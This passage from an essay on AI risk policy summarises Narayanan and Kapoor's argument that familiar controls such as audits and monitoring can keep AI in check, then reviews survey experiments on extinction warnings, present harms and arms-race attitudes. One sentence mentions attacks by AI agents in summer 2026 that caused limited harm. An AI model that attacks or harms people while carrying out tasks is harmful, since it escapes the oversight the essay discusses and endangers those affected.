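Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes, think that even careful talk of catastrophe can misdirect policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories and workers had to adapt. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

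Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policies designed to stop superintelligence would make other dangers worse. If governments allow only a few companies to have powerful models, those companies gain power, and a fault in one model could affect everyone who depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient. For example, an AI model can't detect whether a polite email it writes is part of a fraud, so they think email filters and browsers are better places to stop the fraud.

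They also argue, in a 2024 essay, that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. This is a good objection to the 30 per cent in the worked example, and it is why the early sign matters more than that figure, but it doesn't show that the chance is low. Their confidence in familiar controls also looks less justified after the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, although the harm was limited.

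Their argument is strongest against warnings that call for a particular restriction without weighing its drawbacks. It is weaker against outside testing, which would be useful whether AI turned out to be a normal technology or a catastrophic one.

### Experiments on messages

One version of the objection is that frightening people about extinction makes them forget the harm AI is already doing. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the much greater concern.

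This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a legislator who spends a month on a bill about extinction risk has a month less for everything else.

An older experiment comes closer to measuring support for racing. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Participants read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read an article about staying ahead of China, another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read about using AI for all humanity, and a control group read no article. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the country should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

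On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, which suggests that many hadn't noticed the conflict between them. Those who had read about the dangers of a race agreed more with cooperation than with investment, so this warning did not make people keener to race. But in this warning, the race itself was the danger and cooperation was the answer. Warning people only that AI would be enormously powerful might have a different effect.

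The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of the danger, has tested articles and videos, including Yudkowsky's piece in *TIME*. In the discussion of MIRI's change of strategy, someone from the group called the article's results "pretty good". The group wants such messages to work, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Ordinary surveys can't replace these experiments. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more worried that regulation was insufficient, but the fear may not have caused the worry. Most of the public already favours regulating AI, according to polls reviewed in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), so a frightening message may add little to general support. Researchers would learn more by asking whether people would accept the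 costs of regulation.

None of these experiments compared a conditional warning with an unconditional one, or a blunt warning with a cautious one from the same speaker. They measured survey answers, not later votes. They also sampled the general public, while the strongest evidence that warnings sped up AI concerns a handful of founders and investors. If a warning made 10,799 readers slightly more cautious and inspired one to start an AI company, it would look successful in a survey experiment.
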